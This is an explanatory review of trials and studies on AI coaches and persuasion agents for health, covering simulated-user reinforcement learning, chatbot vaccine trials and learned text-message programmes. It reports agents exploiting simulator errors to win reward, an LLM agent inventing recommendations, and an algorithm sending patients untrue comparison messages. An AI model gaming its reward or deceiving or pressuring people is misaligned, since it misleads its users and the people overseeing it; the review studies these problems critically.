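They also trained agents to give emotional support, and 15 users each discussed a problem of their own choice, such as depression or trouble at work. Users' ratings of their negative emotion fell by an average of 1.7 points on a five-point scale with the new agent and 1.4 with the next best. Real people judged the result here, but only at the end of the chat.

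### Rewarding each change of belief

If an agent is rewarded only at the end of a conversation, it can't easily learn which of its replies helped. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) reward the agent after every turn, based on how the simulated listener's belief has changed.

A language model plays the listener, with a hidden profile that includes a reason for resisting, such as a dislike of pressure or mixed feelings about the request. After each reply, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and uses it to ask the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. Each answer's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", so it ranges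 from −1 to 1. The belief is the average of the three scores, and the turn's reward is half the change in belief.

In one scenario, a lab manager tries to persuade a senior researcher to repeat an experiment before publishing. After the second turn, the scores are −0.98, −1.00 and −0.96, so the belief, which is their average, is −0.98. The manager then offers a concrete 30-day plan without forms or committees, and the scores change to 0.99, −0.64 and 1.00, which average 0.45. The reward for that turn is (0.45 + 0.98) / 2, or about 0.72. Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to half the change in belief from start to finish, so the agent gains nothing just by talking longer.

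The agent also receives a final reward based on the listener's response: 3 for acceptance, 1 for a conditional yes, −1 for remaining undecided and −3 for a refusal. A separate model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the strategy. On 120 new scenarios, the trained agent won full acceptance in 52.5%, compared with 35.8% for an agent trained without the belief rewards and 25.8% for the best untrained competitor, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model playing the listener decided whether each attempt had succeeded. Liu and colleagues did not test the agent on people.

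The balance between the two kinds of reward strongly affected acceptance. When the researchers doubled the weight of the belief rewards, the best resulting agent moved the listener's belief just as far but won full acceptance in only 30% of scenarios. Open questions about the listener's concerns raised belief most. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, had the strongest link with acceptance but did the least for the belief score. An agent trained with too much weight on belief will therefore keep asking good questions but seldom get an agreement.

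### From simulated agreement to real change

Stronger models won't necessarily make better simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language-model simulators with 451 real people on tasks that did not involve persuasion. More capable models were not reliably more like people, and the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than real people did. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports that direct comparisons of simulated and real users in conversation were still scarce.

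As with exaggerated effort ratings, a bias does little harm if it is the same for every strategy. It does more harm if it favours one strategy over another, because an RL algorithm searches for whatever earns the most reward, even if that reward comes from a mistake in the simulator. Suppose three strategies would persuade 30%, 28% and 20% of real people, and the simulator estimates 32%, 27% and 45%. The simulator is nearly right about the first two, but the agent will always use the third, which is the worst. The more strategies an agent can choose from and the more turns it has, the more likely it is to find such a mistake.

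Something similar happened when Liu and colleagues doubled the weight of the belief rewards. Late in training, the agent won more acceptances in its training conversations, but its full acceptance rate on new scenarios fell from 25% to 17.5%. A developer who looked only at the training results would have chosen this weight, which was the worst of the three the researchers tried.

As a precaution, developers can test an agent on simulated users played by models other than the one it trained with. On a set of 60 scenarios, Liu and colleagues' agent persuaded 52% of listeners played by the model it had trained with, 75% of those played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5. It did better than the other persuaders with all three, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. But its success rate with listeners who had mixed feelings ranged from 12.5% to 62.5%, depending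 on which model played them. Many smokers have mixed feelings about quitting, and a developer can learn little from these results about how they would respond.

Different models can also make the same mistake, especially if they follow the same instructions. In this study, the listener is told to end the conversation when the persuader keeps repeating a point, and the persuader is advised to ask about concerns first and change approach quickly after a rebuff. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that success partly measures how well an agent follows this advice. The simulation cannot show whether real people respond as the theories behind the instructions predict.

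Even an agent trained on a perfect simulation of these conversations would still be far from ready to coach people on their health. A donor decides once, during the chat, whether to give a dollar or two, whereas a smoker who wants to quit has to resist cravings for months, mostly when no coach is present. Pressure that makes it awkward to refuse may be enough to get a donation but useless against a craving the next morning. The simulation tests only whether the listener agrees, not whether they follow through. Among real people, over a third of those who agreed to donate gave nothing, although they only had to type in an amount a few minutes later. The health-care scenarios don't necessarily involve health behaviour either. In one, a hospital executive tries to persuade a senior doctor to adopt a new protocol for sepsis.

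A developer who has data from a randomised study can use it to check a simulator before training an agent on it. The developer runs the same study on simulated users and compares their responses to each strategy with those of the real participants. The test by Albers and colleagues was a check of this kind.

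## Conversational coaches tested on people

Few teams have tested a learned conversational policy on real users. Albers and colleagues did so with Sam in May and June 2021, comparing four increasingly elaborate ways of choosing an appeal. The extra complexity made little difference to how hard people tried.

### The experiment with Sam

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 1,406 people who started the screening questionnaire, 922 were eligible, and none of these were in another programme for quitting. Those who stayed in the study completed a questionnaire about themselves and then talked to Sam up to five times.

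After the two sessions with random appeals, the researchers randomly assigned participants to the four versions of the algorithm, keeping the groups similar in gender, personality, readiness to exercise and effort on the first activity.

The table gives the average effort, from 0 to 10, that people reported for the activity Sam proposed in each session.

| Version | Appeal it chose from session 3 | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
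|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | Best average reward across all users | 5.55 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 5.59 |
| State average | Best average reward in the user's state | 5.54 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 5.46 |
| Q-value | Highest Q-value in the user's state | 5.48 | 5.40 | 5.32 | 5.88 |
| Similarity-weighted | Highest Q-value, with more weight on similar users' records | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.29 | 5.11 |

Between the first two sessions and the last two, average effort rose by 0.16 points with the Q-value version and by 0.02 with the overall average. It fell by 0.04 with the state average and by 0.09 with similarity weighting. These changes are tiny compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was nearly 3 points. The largest change from session 1 to session 4 was the Q-value version's rise of 0.40, or 0.14 standard deviations. Users also rated how much the conversations had motivated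 them. The largest rise in that rating was 0.20 standard deviations, again with the Q-value version.

### A possible late gain

Albers and colleagues predicted that effort would rise more with the more complex versions once Sam stopped choosing at random. Using Bayesian statistics, they calculated a 0.39 probability that this was true, given the data. They estimated the difference between the simplest and the most complex version at −0.05 points, with a 95% range from −0.43 to 0.33, so complexity is unlikely to have produced a large overall gain.

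This calculation fits a single trend across the four versions, so it can miss a benefit that only one of them has. The trend was almost flat because the Q-value version gained the most, while the similarity-weighted version, which is one step more complex, lost the most.

The researchers also examined whether the more complex versions improved more between sessions 3 and 4. The probability that they did was 0.70, which is "not worth betting on" under the guidelines the researchers followed. A late gain would make sense for an agent that plans ahead, and the Q-value version's average did dip slightly in session 3 before reaching the highest figure in the table in session 4. But two sessions are too few to tell such a pattern from chance.

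Among the 269 people who felt most involved in their activities, the probability of a larger late gain was 0.96, which is "too good to disregard" by the same guidelines. Albers and colleagues explain this with the elaboration likelihood model, in which involved people are likely to think harder about a message.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this number. The analysis was exploratory and was one of six that the researchers ran on the more and less involved participants. For the same 269 people, the probability that complexity increased effort overall was only 0.20, and the simplest version produced the largest rise from the first two sessions to the last two. Involvement was also rated late, so the algorithm could have influenced who counted as involved. Among the less involved, the probability of a larger late gain was 0.26, and the probability that complexity increased motivation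 was 0.16.

### Why similar users' records did not help

The similarity-weighted version differed from the Q-value version only in how much weight it gave to each person's records, and its users reported 0.77 points less effort in session 4. With about 130 people in each group, a difference this large between two given versions would arise by chance about one time in 25. But the four versions form six pairs, so the chance of at least one such difference is about one in six. The weighting showed no sign of helping and may have reduced effort.

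Albers and colleagues had good reason to expect a benefit, because many earlier studies had linked personality and readiness to change with responses to persuasion. They now suspect they needed traits more closely related to the problem, such as whether people see themselves as quitters. Their personality measure was also rough, since it used ten questions to cover five traits.

Weighting records by similarity also makes the estimates less precise. If similarity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a weighted average of Sam's 13 or so records per combination of state and action is only about as precise as a plain average of 10. If most people are about equally similar to the user, weighting loses little precision but hardly changes the policy. It helps only when the traits clearly separate people who respond differently to the same appeal.

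### Unstable policies

The researchers also hypothesised that one policy could serve both the smoking and the exercise activities. They tested this on repeated random draws of 1,000 records of each kind. Across the three versions that use the person's state, kappa between the combined policy and the policies for one kind of activity ranged from 0.26 to 0.49, which they interpreted as fair to moderate agreement.

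This probably overstates how well a policy transfers from one kind of activity to the other, because half of the records used to build the combined policy were of the same kind as those used to build the policy it was compared with. The researchers did not directly compare the smoking policy with the exercise policy.

Policies learned from a single kind of activity were unstable too. The study had 1,175 smoking records, so two random draws of 1,000 share about 85% of their records, but agreement between policies from such draws (kappa) was only 0.42 to 0.56, depending on the version. If policies use all five actions equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they choose the same appeal in about five of the eight states, so swapping about 15% of the records was enough to change the appeal in the other three. The policies that smokers received in the experiment came from about half as many records,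 so a slightly different group of early users could have led to quite different advice.

### What the experiment left out

No group continued to get random appeals after session 2, so the experiment can't show whether any of the learned policies beat random choice. For example, effort with random appeals might have dropped from 5.5 to 5.0 as the novelty wore off, in which case a version that kept effort at 5.5 added half a point. Sam's results are also compatible with effort staying at 5.5 under random appeals, in which case the same version added nothing.

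The experiment can only compare a very simple learned rule, which reminds everyone of their commitment, with three more complicated ones. Even for this comparison, the groups were small. The researchers calculated that they had a 78% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations (about 0.9 points of effort) between two versions. The largest difference in session 3 was 0.1 standard deviations, and they would have needed about 1,600 people in each group to detect that reliably.

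Earlier work also found small effects. Albers and colleagues cite a snacking study by Kaptein and colleagues, in which a tailored message changed the number of snacks eaten per day by 0.08 compared with a random one.

Participants also reported their own effort, and nobody checked whether they had done the activities. Prolific's rules required payment of at least five pounds an hour, which gave people a reason to return even if they found Sam dull. Users of a free app aren't paid, so the experiment can't show whether a better choice of appeal would keep them.

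The study lasted six weeks, and the researchers did not measure whether people quit smoking. Even if a version had clearly increased effort, they would have needed a much longer trial, with a test for smoking at the end, to show that it helped anyone quit.

### Chatbots compared with written information

All four groups had the same kind of conversation with Sam, so the experiment can't show whether talking to a coach is better than reading the same advice. Trials of chatbots built on large language models offer some evidence on this, though these chatbots had not learned from what earlier users did after their conversations.

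The most careful comparison concerns vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and other cancers. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, randomised 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children had not had the vaccine or might not have had it. One group received no message, and another read government health information for at least three minutes. The rest spent at least three minutes with one of two chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, both instructed to encourage vaccination. One wrote in the model's usual style, with long answers and bullet points, and the other gave short, conversational replies.

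Parents then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to have their child vaccinated within 12 months. Compared with no message, the written information raised this intention by 0.53 standard deviations, the usual-style chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational one by 0.33. An earlier version of the paper, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), gives the effects in points for the 930 parents in its main analysis.

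| Compared with no message | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written information | About 12 points | 7.1 points | 7.4 points |
| Usual-style chatbot | 10.3 points | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Conversational chatbot | 7.1 points | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Without the reading group, the chatbots would have looked successful in the trial, at least on the first day. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," says the senior researcher, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026). The same applies to a learning coach. If people do better with one than without, the cause may be the information it gives or the attention it draws to their health, and a leaflet can provide some of both.

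Parents who used the chatbots also spent most of the chat reading. On average, they typed 67 words and the chatbots replied with 623, about as many as in the written information. A leaflet gives readers all its main points, but a chatbot may cover only those that come up in the chat. This might explain why the leaflet's effect lasted longer, although the researchers did not test it.

The comparison somewhat favoured the written information because parents had to stay with it for three minutes. Penn Engineering reports that the researchers doubted every hesitant parent would choose to spend that long on a public health webpage. A chatbot may hold people's attention better. Parents spent an average of 70 seconds longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the text and found it more empathetic, but they judged both chatbots less effective than the text.

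Sehgal and colleagues also analysed the chatbots' strategies. Parents reported higher intentions after conversations that referred more to trusted experts or to protecting the community, and lower intentions after conversations that discussed safety more. As in the Hong Kong counselling chats, the strategies may not have caused these differences, because parents worried about side effects ask about them. An agent that learned from these chats without allowing for this could learn to avoid the questions that hesitant parents most want answered.

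### Intentions and appointments

Neither the written information nor the chatbots increased the share of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated, or the share who clicked on a link to book an appointment. Forty-five days may be too short to show an effect, especially as the question about intention covered a whole year. The researchers also point to obstacles that messages can't remove, such as cost, lack of time and poor access to a doctor.

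Earlier trials had more encouraging results. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, American parents who talked to GPT-4 Turbo reported intentions to vaccinate that were about 4 points higher for sons and 3.5 points higher for daughters than those of parents who read an official brochure. But according to Sehgal and colleagues, the brochure readers had to read for only one minute, while the chats lasted 12 minutes on average. The extra time could account for the difference.

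*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a school-based trial in China that gave one group of parents access to a chatbot for two weeks. These parents were almost four times as likely to schedule or obtain the vaccine for their daughters as parents who received usual care. They were also more likely to consult a health professional about it (49.1% compared with 17.6%). But willingness to vaccinate fell by three to four percentage points in both groups.

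Over 70% of the Chinese parents were willing from the start, whereas the parents in Sehgal's trial began with an average intention of 28 out of 100. A chatbot may do more for people who already agree but have not yet acted, perhaps because it can answer practical questions as they arise. The Chinese trial had no group that received good written information for two weeks, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from conversation.

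Using intention as a reward would also have misled an agent in both trials, but in opposite directions. In Sehgal's trial, intention rose at first but vaccination did not. In the Chinese trial, more parents took steps towards vaccination although willingness did not rise. An agent trained only on stated intentions would have learned that the chatbots worked in the first trial but not in the second.

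### Advice that people follow

Health chatbots can also influence what people do without making them better off. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which people had one session with GPT-4o, discussing either a personal problem or their hobbies and interests. Both groups had a friendly conversation, so a difference between them would come from the advice. People readily followed the advice, but it did not improve their well-being.

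*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) proposes a model in which an agent's behaviour depends on its information about itself, the user and the situation. The paper describes a preliminary test in which 113 people talked to a GPT-4 agent about choices in fitness, nutrition and investment. Participants divided up a resource, such as money to invest, before the conversation and could change the division afterwards.

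People moved further towards the agent's recommendation when the agent had information about them, such as their age and earlier conversations, or detailed information about the options. Giving the agent a more assertive and outgoing personality had no significant effect. Without details of the options, the agent sometimes made up its recommendations. If success were measured only by how far people follow advice, a made-up recommendation would count as a success when the user accepted it.

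These results suggest that conversation has a practical advantage over Sam's templates because the agent can use details no designer could have listed in advance. But people made their choices within an experiment, and the researchers did not check whether anyone exercised or ate differently afterwards.

*LLM-based conversational agents for behaviour change support* (Meyer and Elsweiler, 2025) reports a preregistered randomised trial of MIcha, a GPT-4 chatbot that uses the principles of motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change. The trial examined efficacy, safety and how users behaved in the chat. Like most tests of language-model health coaches so far, it covered a single session, so it can't show whether people keep up a change over months.

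In a second study from Vonschallen's group, *Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT played a robot trying to persuade a scripted elderly patient to go to physiotherapy. The patient gave the same four replies in every dialogue, saying first that they were not in the mood, then that they were still not up for it, then that their knee hurt, and finally that they thought they had the flu. The researchers varied the information they gave the model, for example by telling it that the patient was 85 and a former administrative assistant. They then asked 27 observers to rate a selection of the dialogues.

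Observers found the agent more persuasive when it was given an assertive and expressive personality or the patient's age and former job. Giving it a list of the benefits of physiotherapy made no significant difference, perhaps because the model's training already covered them. Because the patient's lines are fixed, the versions are easy to compare, but nothing the agent writes can change the patient's mind. The ratings measure how persuasive the agent sounds to observers, not whether it would persuade someone with a sore knee to do the exercises.

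The script allows a simple check of whether the agent stops persuading when it should. In the version with the least information, the agent suggested telling the physiotherapist about the knee and rescheduling because of the flu. A reward based only on attendance would favour continuing to press the person to attend.

*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a paper on nutrition chatbots, criticises earlier evaluations of language models in nutrition for judging only the models' output and collecting no evidence of how the models affected people in practice. Good advice and a pleasant manner are useful, but studies also need to measure what people eat.

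### MoveMentor

One trial combines conversation with learning from behaviour. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone app for inactive office workers in Australia. The app holds short scripted conversations about topics such as building an exercise habit. It passes unexpected questions to Google's language model Gemini, along with the user's recent activity and the local weather, so someone with a sore calf can ask how to stay active and get an answer that takes account of both.

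A contextual bandit selects MoveMentor's notifications using Fitbit activity data, the weather, and the user's preferences and ratings of earlier notifications. It favours notifications that have been followed by more activity. Before the trial, 300 test users helped to train it over six months. The bandit does not choose what Gemini writes, so the part of the app that learns from behaviour is largely separate from the part that answers open questions.

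The planned trial will randomise 198 people to get the app either at the start or only after the trial. The main outcome is moderate-to-vigorous activity, which participants record with a wrist monitor for a week at the start, after three months and after six months. This is a better measure than Sam's effort ratings because participants do not choose what the monitor records, and six months is long enough for the app's novelty to wear off.

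The Australian and New Zealand registry (ANZCTR) lists the trial as *Do artificially intelligent chatbots work to increase physical activity?*, registered in March 2024. The team had apparently not published any results by early December 2026. The registry also lists a separate 14-week study of the app in people aged 65 or older, *The feasibility and preliminary effectiveness of a machine learning (ML)-based digital assistant*.

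Scimex's *Out with the life coach, in with the chatbot*, a press release about an earlier meta-analysis, attributes an extra 735 steps a day to health chatbots. Vandelanotte and colleagues describe the results of previous research on machine learning and exercise as promising but the methods as weak. They also note that most of the chatbots did not learn from activity data.

Vandelanotte and colleagues' trial will show whether the whole package works, but not which part is responsible. People in the app group also get a Fitbit, help with planning, and daily goals that adjust to their progress, while the comparison group gets none of these. The team excluded anyone who had recently used an activity tracker, so the Fitbit alone could make a difference. They argue that a new program should be shown to work against no treatment before anyone compares it with alternatives. To measure what the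 bandit adds, they would need another group with the same app and Fitbit but randomly chosen notifications.

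## Trials of learned text messages and notifications

To test whether learning helps, researchers have to send messages to the comparison group too. If only one group gets messages, any difference between the groups could come from the learning or from a daily reminder to walk. If the comparison group gets random messages from the same collection, equally often, the groups differ only in how the program chooses messages. Researchers can also compare learned messages with messages chosen by a fixed rule from people's answers to a few initial questions, which tests whether learning from behaviour works better than relying on those answers.

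An agent that outperforms random messages may only have found the one message that works best for nearly everybody, which a fixed rule could send just as well. Some of the trials described here include a group that receives random messages, but none includes a group that always receives the single best message.

### An early pilot in diabetes

*Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes* (Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues, 2017) fully describes the pilot that Hochberg's team first reported in a 2016 letter. Of 27 inactive patients with type 2 diabetes, 20 got feedback on their walking on most days and seven got the same reminder every week. The groups therefore differed in how often they got messages as well as in how the program chose them.

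Yom-Tov and colleagues made a second comparison within the treated group, for whom a fixed rule chose the messages for three months before the learning algorithm took over. Walking time was almost flat under the rule and rose under the learned policy. But the learned messages always came later, so a change of season or the loss of less willing patients could also have caused the increase.

The most successful message told patients that they were exercising more than the average person in their group. These groups did not exist; the researchers let the algorithm send messages whether or not they were true. In the final questionnaire, 56% of the treated patients and 67% of the others said they had become more active, but the phones recorded a rise in activity only under the learned policy.

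### REINFORCE: taking diabetes tablets

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports REINFORCE, a trial in which 60 patients with type 2 diabetes kept their tablets in electronic bottles that recorded when they took them. A contextual bandit chose a daily text message for 29 of the patients. It decided separately on five features of the message, such as whether to mention the patient's family or report how many days in the past week the patient had taken the tablets. The other 31 patients got no such messages.

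Over six months, the first group took 74.3% of their doses and the second 67.7%, a difference of 6.6 points. After adjusting for differences between the groups at the start, such as education and number of medicines, Lauffenburger and colleagues estimated the gain at 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). About half of that estimate comes from the adjustment. Adherence varied so much between patients that chance alone would produce an unadjusted gap of 6.6 points or more about 40% of the time.

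The researchers also report a gain of 33.6 points among the 34 patients with the lower blood sugar readings. For that to fit the overall average, the other 26 would have had to do about 13 points worse with messages than without them. It is more likely that the estimate is unreliable because the groups are so small.

Lauffenburger and colleagues did not include a group that received generic messages, partly because they wanted to test the largest effect the program could have. They acknowledge that the trial therefore can't show what personalisation adds, so even if the gain is real, it is unclear how much of it came from learning.

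The researchers looked for signs of learning in the algorithm's choices. At first it often sent messages about the harm of missing tablets, and later it sent more about the benefits of taking them. The five message features also explained a growing share of the daily variation in adherence, more than 40% by the end. But this share does not measure the messages' effect, because the algorithm already had data on whether the patient had taken that day's tablets when it chose a message. If it sent a certain kind of message mostly on days when the patient had taken them, adherence would be high on those days whatever the text contained.

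In a further exploratory analysis, 16 of the 29 patients took their tablets equally reliably after every kind of message. If most patients are like this, an agent's choice of message would make little difference to adherence.

### DIAMANTE: a gain that may be catching up

The DIAMANTE trial, which Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) reported in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, included the group that REINFORCE lacked. It recruited people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, some through public clinics in San Francisco and others online. The pandemic interrupted recruitment, and the analysis included 168 people instead of the planned 276.

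For 24 weeks, a contextual bandit chose the daily step feedback and daily motivational message sent to one group. A second group got texts picked at random from the same collection. All three groups got a weekly question about mood, and the third group got nothing else. The table gives the researchers' estimates of average daily steps. The final level is calculated from the other two columns.

| Group | Steps at the start | Gain over 24 weeks | Steps at the end |
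|---|---|---|---|
| Learned messages | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |

The learned group gained ten times as much as the random group but ended only 46 steps ahead of it, because it had started about 500 steps behind. The gap in raw counts on the first day was even larger, with 2,277 steps for the learned group and 3,471 for the random group. Chance can easily produce differences of this size in groups of about 55, but a group that happens to start during an unusually inactive period will tend to walk more later, whatever messages it gets.

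The learned group also got more messages, about 1.85 texts a day against 1.56, or 18% more. The random program sent no feedback on 19.5% of occasions and no motivational message on 24.3%, compared with 6.0% and 9.3% for the agent. Sending more may have been sensible, but a program could also do that without learning, by sending randomly chosen texts every day.

The statistical model probably makes the result look more certain than it is. It included a random intercept for each person, which allowed people to start at different levels, but no random slopes, so it assumed that everyone in a group changed at the same rate, apart from daily fluctuations. In reality, people's activity can change for reasons unrelated to the messages, such as getting a dog or injuring a knee. If six of the 55 people in the learned group began to walk 5,000 more steps a day for such reasons, the group's average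 would rise by 545 steps, nearly the whole gain. The model would treat their hundreds of daily step counts as separate evidence, although they reflect only six changes in people's lives.

If individual changes over the 24 weeks had a standard deviation of 2,000 steps, the 547-step difference in gain between the learned and random groups would have a 95% range from about −200 to 1,300. The published analysis implies a narrower range, from about 270 to 830. The 2,000 figure is a guess, but a modest one for people whose usual daily steps had a standard deviation of more than 2,200.

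Among the 105 of the 168 participants who were recruited online, the rates of change did not differ significantly between the three groups. Among the 63 clinic patients, the learned group had a clear advantage, and its steps rose by 31%. Aguilera and colleagues suggest that the clinic patients benefited more because they seldom have access to such programs, or because the researchers had designed the messages together with similar people. Either explanation is possible, but the larger benefit could also be due to chance, since each group had only about 20 clinic patients.

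The step counts are also uncertain because participants chose when to carry their phones. Someone who starts keeping the phone in a pocket will appear to walk more. Feedback about steps gives people a reason to do this, and the learned group got more of that feedback.

### StayWell: too little data for each person

Some of the same researchers then ran a larger trial with a similar design. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, studied 1,121 adults who used a texting program called StayWell for 60 days. The program sent tips based on cognitive behavioural therapy and related methods, such as breaking a task into smaller parts, and then asked people to rate their mood from 1 to 9. For one group, the agent chose the kind of tip and the time of day to send it, aiming to make the mood ratings as high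 as possible. A second group got random tips, and a third got only the questions about mood.

Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 24, fell by 3.1 points with learned tips, 2.5 with random tips and 2.7 with the mood questions alone, but these differences were not statistically significant. Anxiety also fell most in the learned group, though the differences narrowly missed significance. All three groups improved by about a quarter, but people often join such a study when they feel worse than usual, and many would have felt better two months later without any texts.

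The agent had very little data to learn from because it built a separate model for each person, using only that person's records. Six kinds of tip at three times of day make 18 combinations, so 60 days would provide about three mood ratings for each, even if the person always replied.

The published message counts suggest that the agent chose tips almost at random. In both groups, participants got about eight tips of each kind on average, and nobody got more than 18 of one kind. An agent that had discovered which tips helped a person would have sent that person those tips far more often. The trial is therefore weak evidence against learning in general. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that the agent might have done better with a model that pooled everyone's data, or in a longer trial.

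After finding no overall difference, the researchers analysed people with milder and more severe symptoms separately. Among the 403 with milder depression, scores fell by 1.2 points more with learned tips than with random ones. This result came from one of four such subgroup analyses, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. The researchers had also excluded 97 people because a coding error kept the agent from choosing their messages as intended.

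Tips may even have discouraged people from answering the mood questions. People who got no tips answered 81% of them, compared with 76% for those who got random tips and 74% for those who got learned ones.

### PEARL: the largest test

PEARL, which Lee and colleagues published in November 2026, is the best test so far of what learning adds. Its groups are far larger than DIAMANTE's, and it compares learned messages with random messages, messages chosen by a fixed rule, and no messages. The researchers recruited participants through the Fitbit app between February and June 2024 and did not pay them. Most of the researchers work for Google, which owns Fitbit.

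The agent had 12 possible actions, each combining one of six themes, such as planning or a person's ability to be active, with a sending time of 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. Every group that received notifications got exactly one a day, so a difference in frequency can't explain the result, though it might in DIAMANTE.

The main outcome was the change in average daily steps from the month before the study to the second month of notifications. The table gives the estimated differences between groups.

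| Comparison | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Learned messages vs none | 296 steps (significant) | 210 steps (significant) |
| Learned vs random messages | 218 steps (significant) | 147 steps (not significant) |
| Learned messages vs fixed rule | 238 steps (significant) | 135 steps (not significant) |
| Random messages vs none | 78 steps (not significant) | 63 steps (not significant) |

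In the second month, people in the learned group walked 490 steps a day more than before the study, which is the figure a company would report if it only compared its users with their own past. About 280 of these steps reflect a rise that also occurred without notifications, perhaps because the weather improved or because people join a fitness study when they are ready to walk more. Another 63 came from getting notifications at all, and the remaining 147 from the way the agent chose them.

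By these estimates, learning accounts for about 70% of the 210-step advantage over no notifications. But the estimates are uncertain: the 95% range for the comparison with random messages runs from about −15 to 309 steps, which is compatible with no benefit or with twice the estimated benefit. According to the abstract, the adaptive approach "outperformed static behavioral rules". This was true in the first month, a secondary outcome, but the main comparison does not establish it.

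The trial may provide stronger evidence than its P values suggest. The published standard error for the comparison with random messages is 82.8 steps. The paper's averages and standard deviations give almost exactly this figure if one treats the month before the study and the second month as measurements of different people. But both months measured the same people, and someone who walks a lot in one month usually walks a lot in another, which makes changes easier to detect. If the correlation between step counts in the two months were 0.5, the standard error would be about 60 steps, and the P value before correction for multiple comparisons would be about 0.01 instead of 0.10.

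This calculation is rough, and only a reanalysis of the individual data could settle the question. That reanalysis would also have to account for the links between people whose records trained the same agent, because ignoring them can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

### Who counted, and what "prespecified" means

Lee and colleagues analysed 7,711 (57%) of the 13,463 people they had enrolled, though the paper gives the proportion as 68%. About 1,500 people withdrew and another 1,500 did not record enough days of steps. Most of the rest were apparently found to be ineligible, for example because they already walked more than 8,000 steps a day.

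Dropping people from the analysis after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. The analysis kept 55% of the control group, 57% of the random group, and 59% of both the agent and fixed-rule groups. If the control group lost more of its least motivated people than the other groups did, the trial would understate the benefit of notifications. The losses could also have led it to overstate the benefit. They are less of a concern when comparing the agent with the fixed rule, because the analysis kept the same share of both groups.

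The researchers registered the trial only after running it, so the registry entry can't confirm the paper's claim that the two-month comparisons were prespecified. It seems unlikely that they chose their main outcome after seeing the results, which is the usual concern with late registration, because the first-month results were much more favourable.

### How much of PEARL's policy was learned

The paper is unclear about how often the agent followed its own recommendation. It gives the agent's epsilon, the probability of a random choice, as 0.7 or 0.8. Taken literally, this means that 70–80% of the notifications in the learned group were random. But the paper states that a lower epsilon means more exploration, which would be true only if epsilon were the probability of following the recommendation. In that case, 20–30% were random.

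The results fit the second reading better, in which the agent made a real choice on 70–80% of days. The learned group walked 218 more steps a day than the random group in the first month. If the agent made a real choice on only 20–30% of days, each choice would have to add roughly 700 to 1,100 steps, which is a lot for one line of text, given that a random notification added 78 steps compared with no notification. Under the second reading, about 300 steps per choice would be enough.

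In the first week, the agent favoured messages about planning and the benefits of exercise, and later messages about ability. Overall, it sent more ability messages and more afternoon messages than the random program did. Of the ratings users gave to ability messages, 90% were thumbs up.

Some of the agent's success may therefore come from learning what suits most people. Lee and colleagues describe afternoon notifications as more effective across all themes, and a rule that sent everyone an ability message at 3 p.m. would use that knowledge without any personal data. PEARL had no group assigned to such a rule, so its results can't show how much the agent gained by tailoring messages to each person.

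The fixed rule did no better than random messages, with an advantage of 12 steps in the second month. It sent people more messages about whatever barriers they had named in a questionnaire. Many of these messages concerned physical opportunity, meaning places and equipment for exercise, which was the theme users liked least. Their comments suggest that the messages often assumed they had stairs or pavements nearby. A person whose street has no pavement would report this barrier and then get more messages that ignore it. The problem may be this set of messages rather than fixed rules in general.

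In the exit survey, 37% of respondents in the learned group rated the notifications as well customised and relevant, compared with 27% of the random group and 25% of the fixed-rule group. But 11% of the control group gave the same rating despite receiving no notifications from the study, so some people evidently answer favourably whatever they are asked about.

A gain of 210 steps is about two minutes of walking. It could still be worthwhile if it lasted and could be spread over a large population at almost no cost, but it had already shrunk from 296 steps in the first month. Lee and colleagues think this may be because the agent's reward covered only the next 24 hours, so the agent was not rewarded for keeping people interested for longer.

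### An automated programme and human coaches

Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer trial that measured health more directly. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, they randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes and overweight or obesity to either an app called Sweetch or a programme with human coaches. After 12 months, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the coached group had met the goal for reducing their risk of diabetes.

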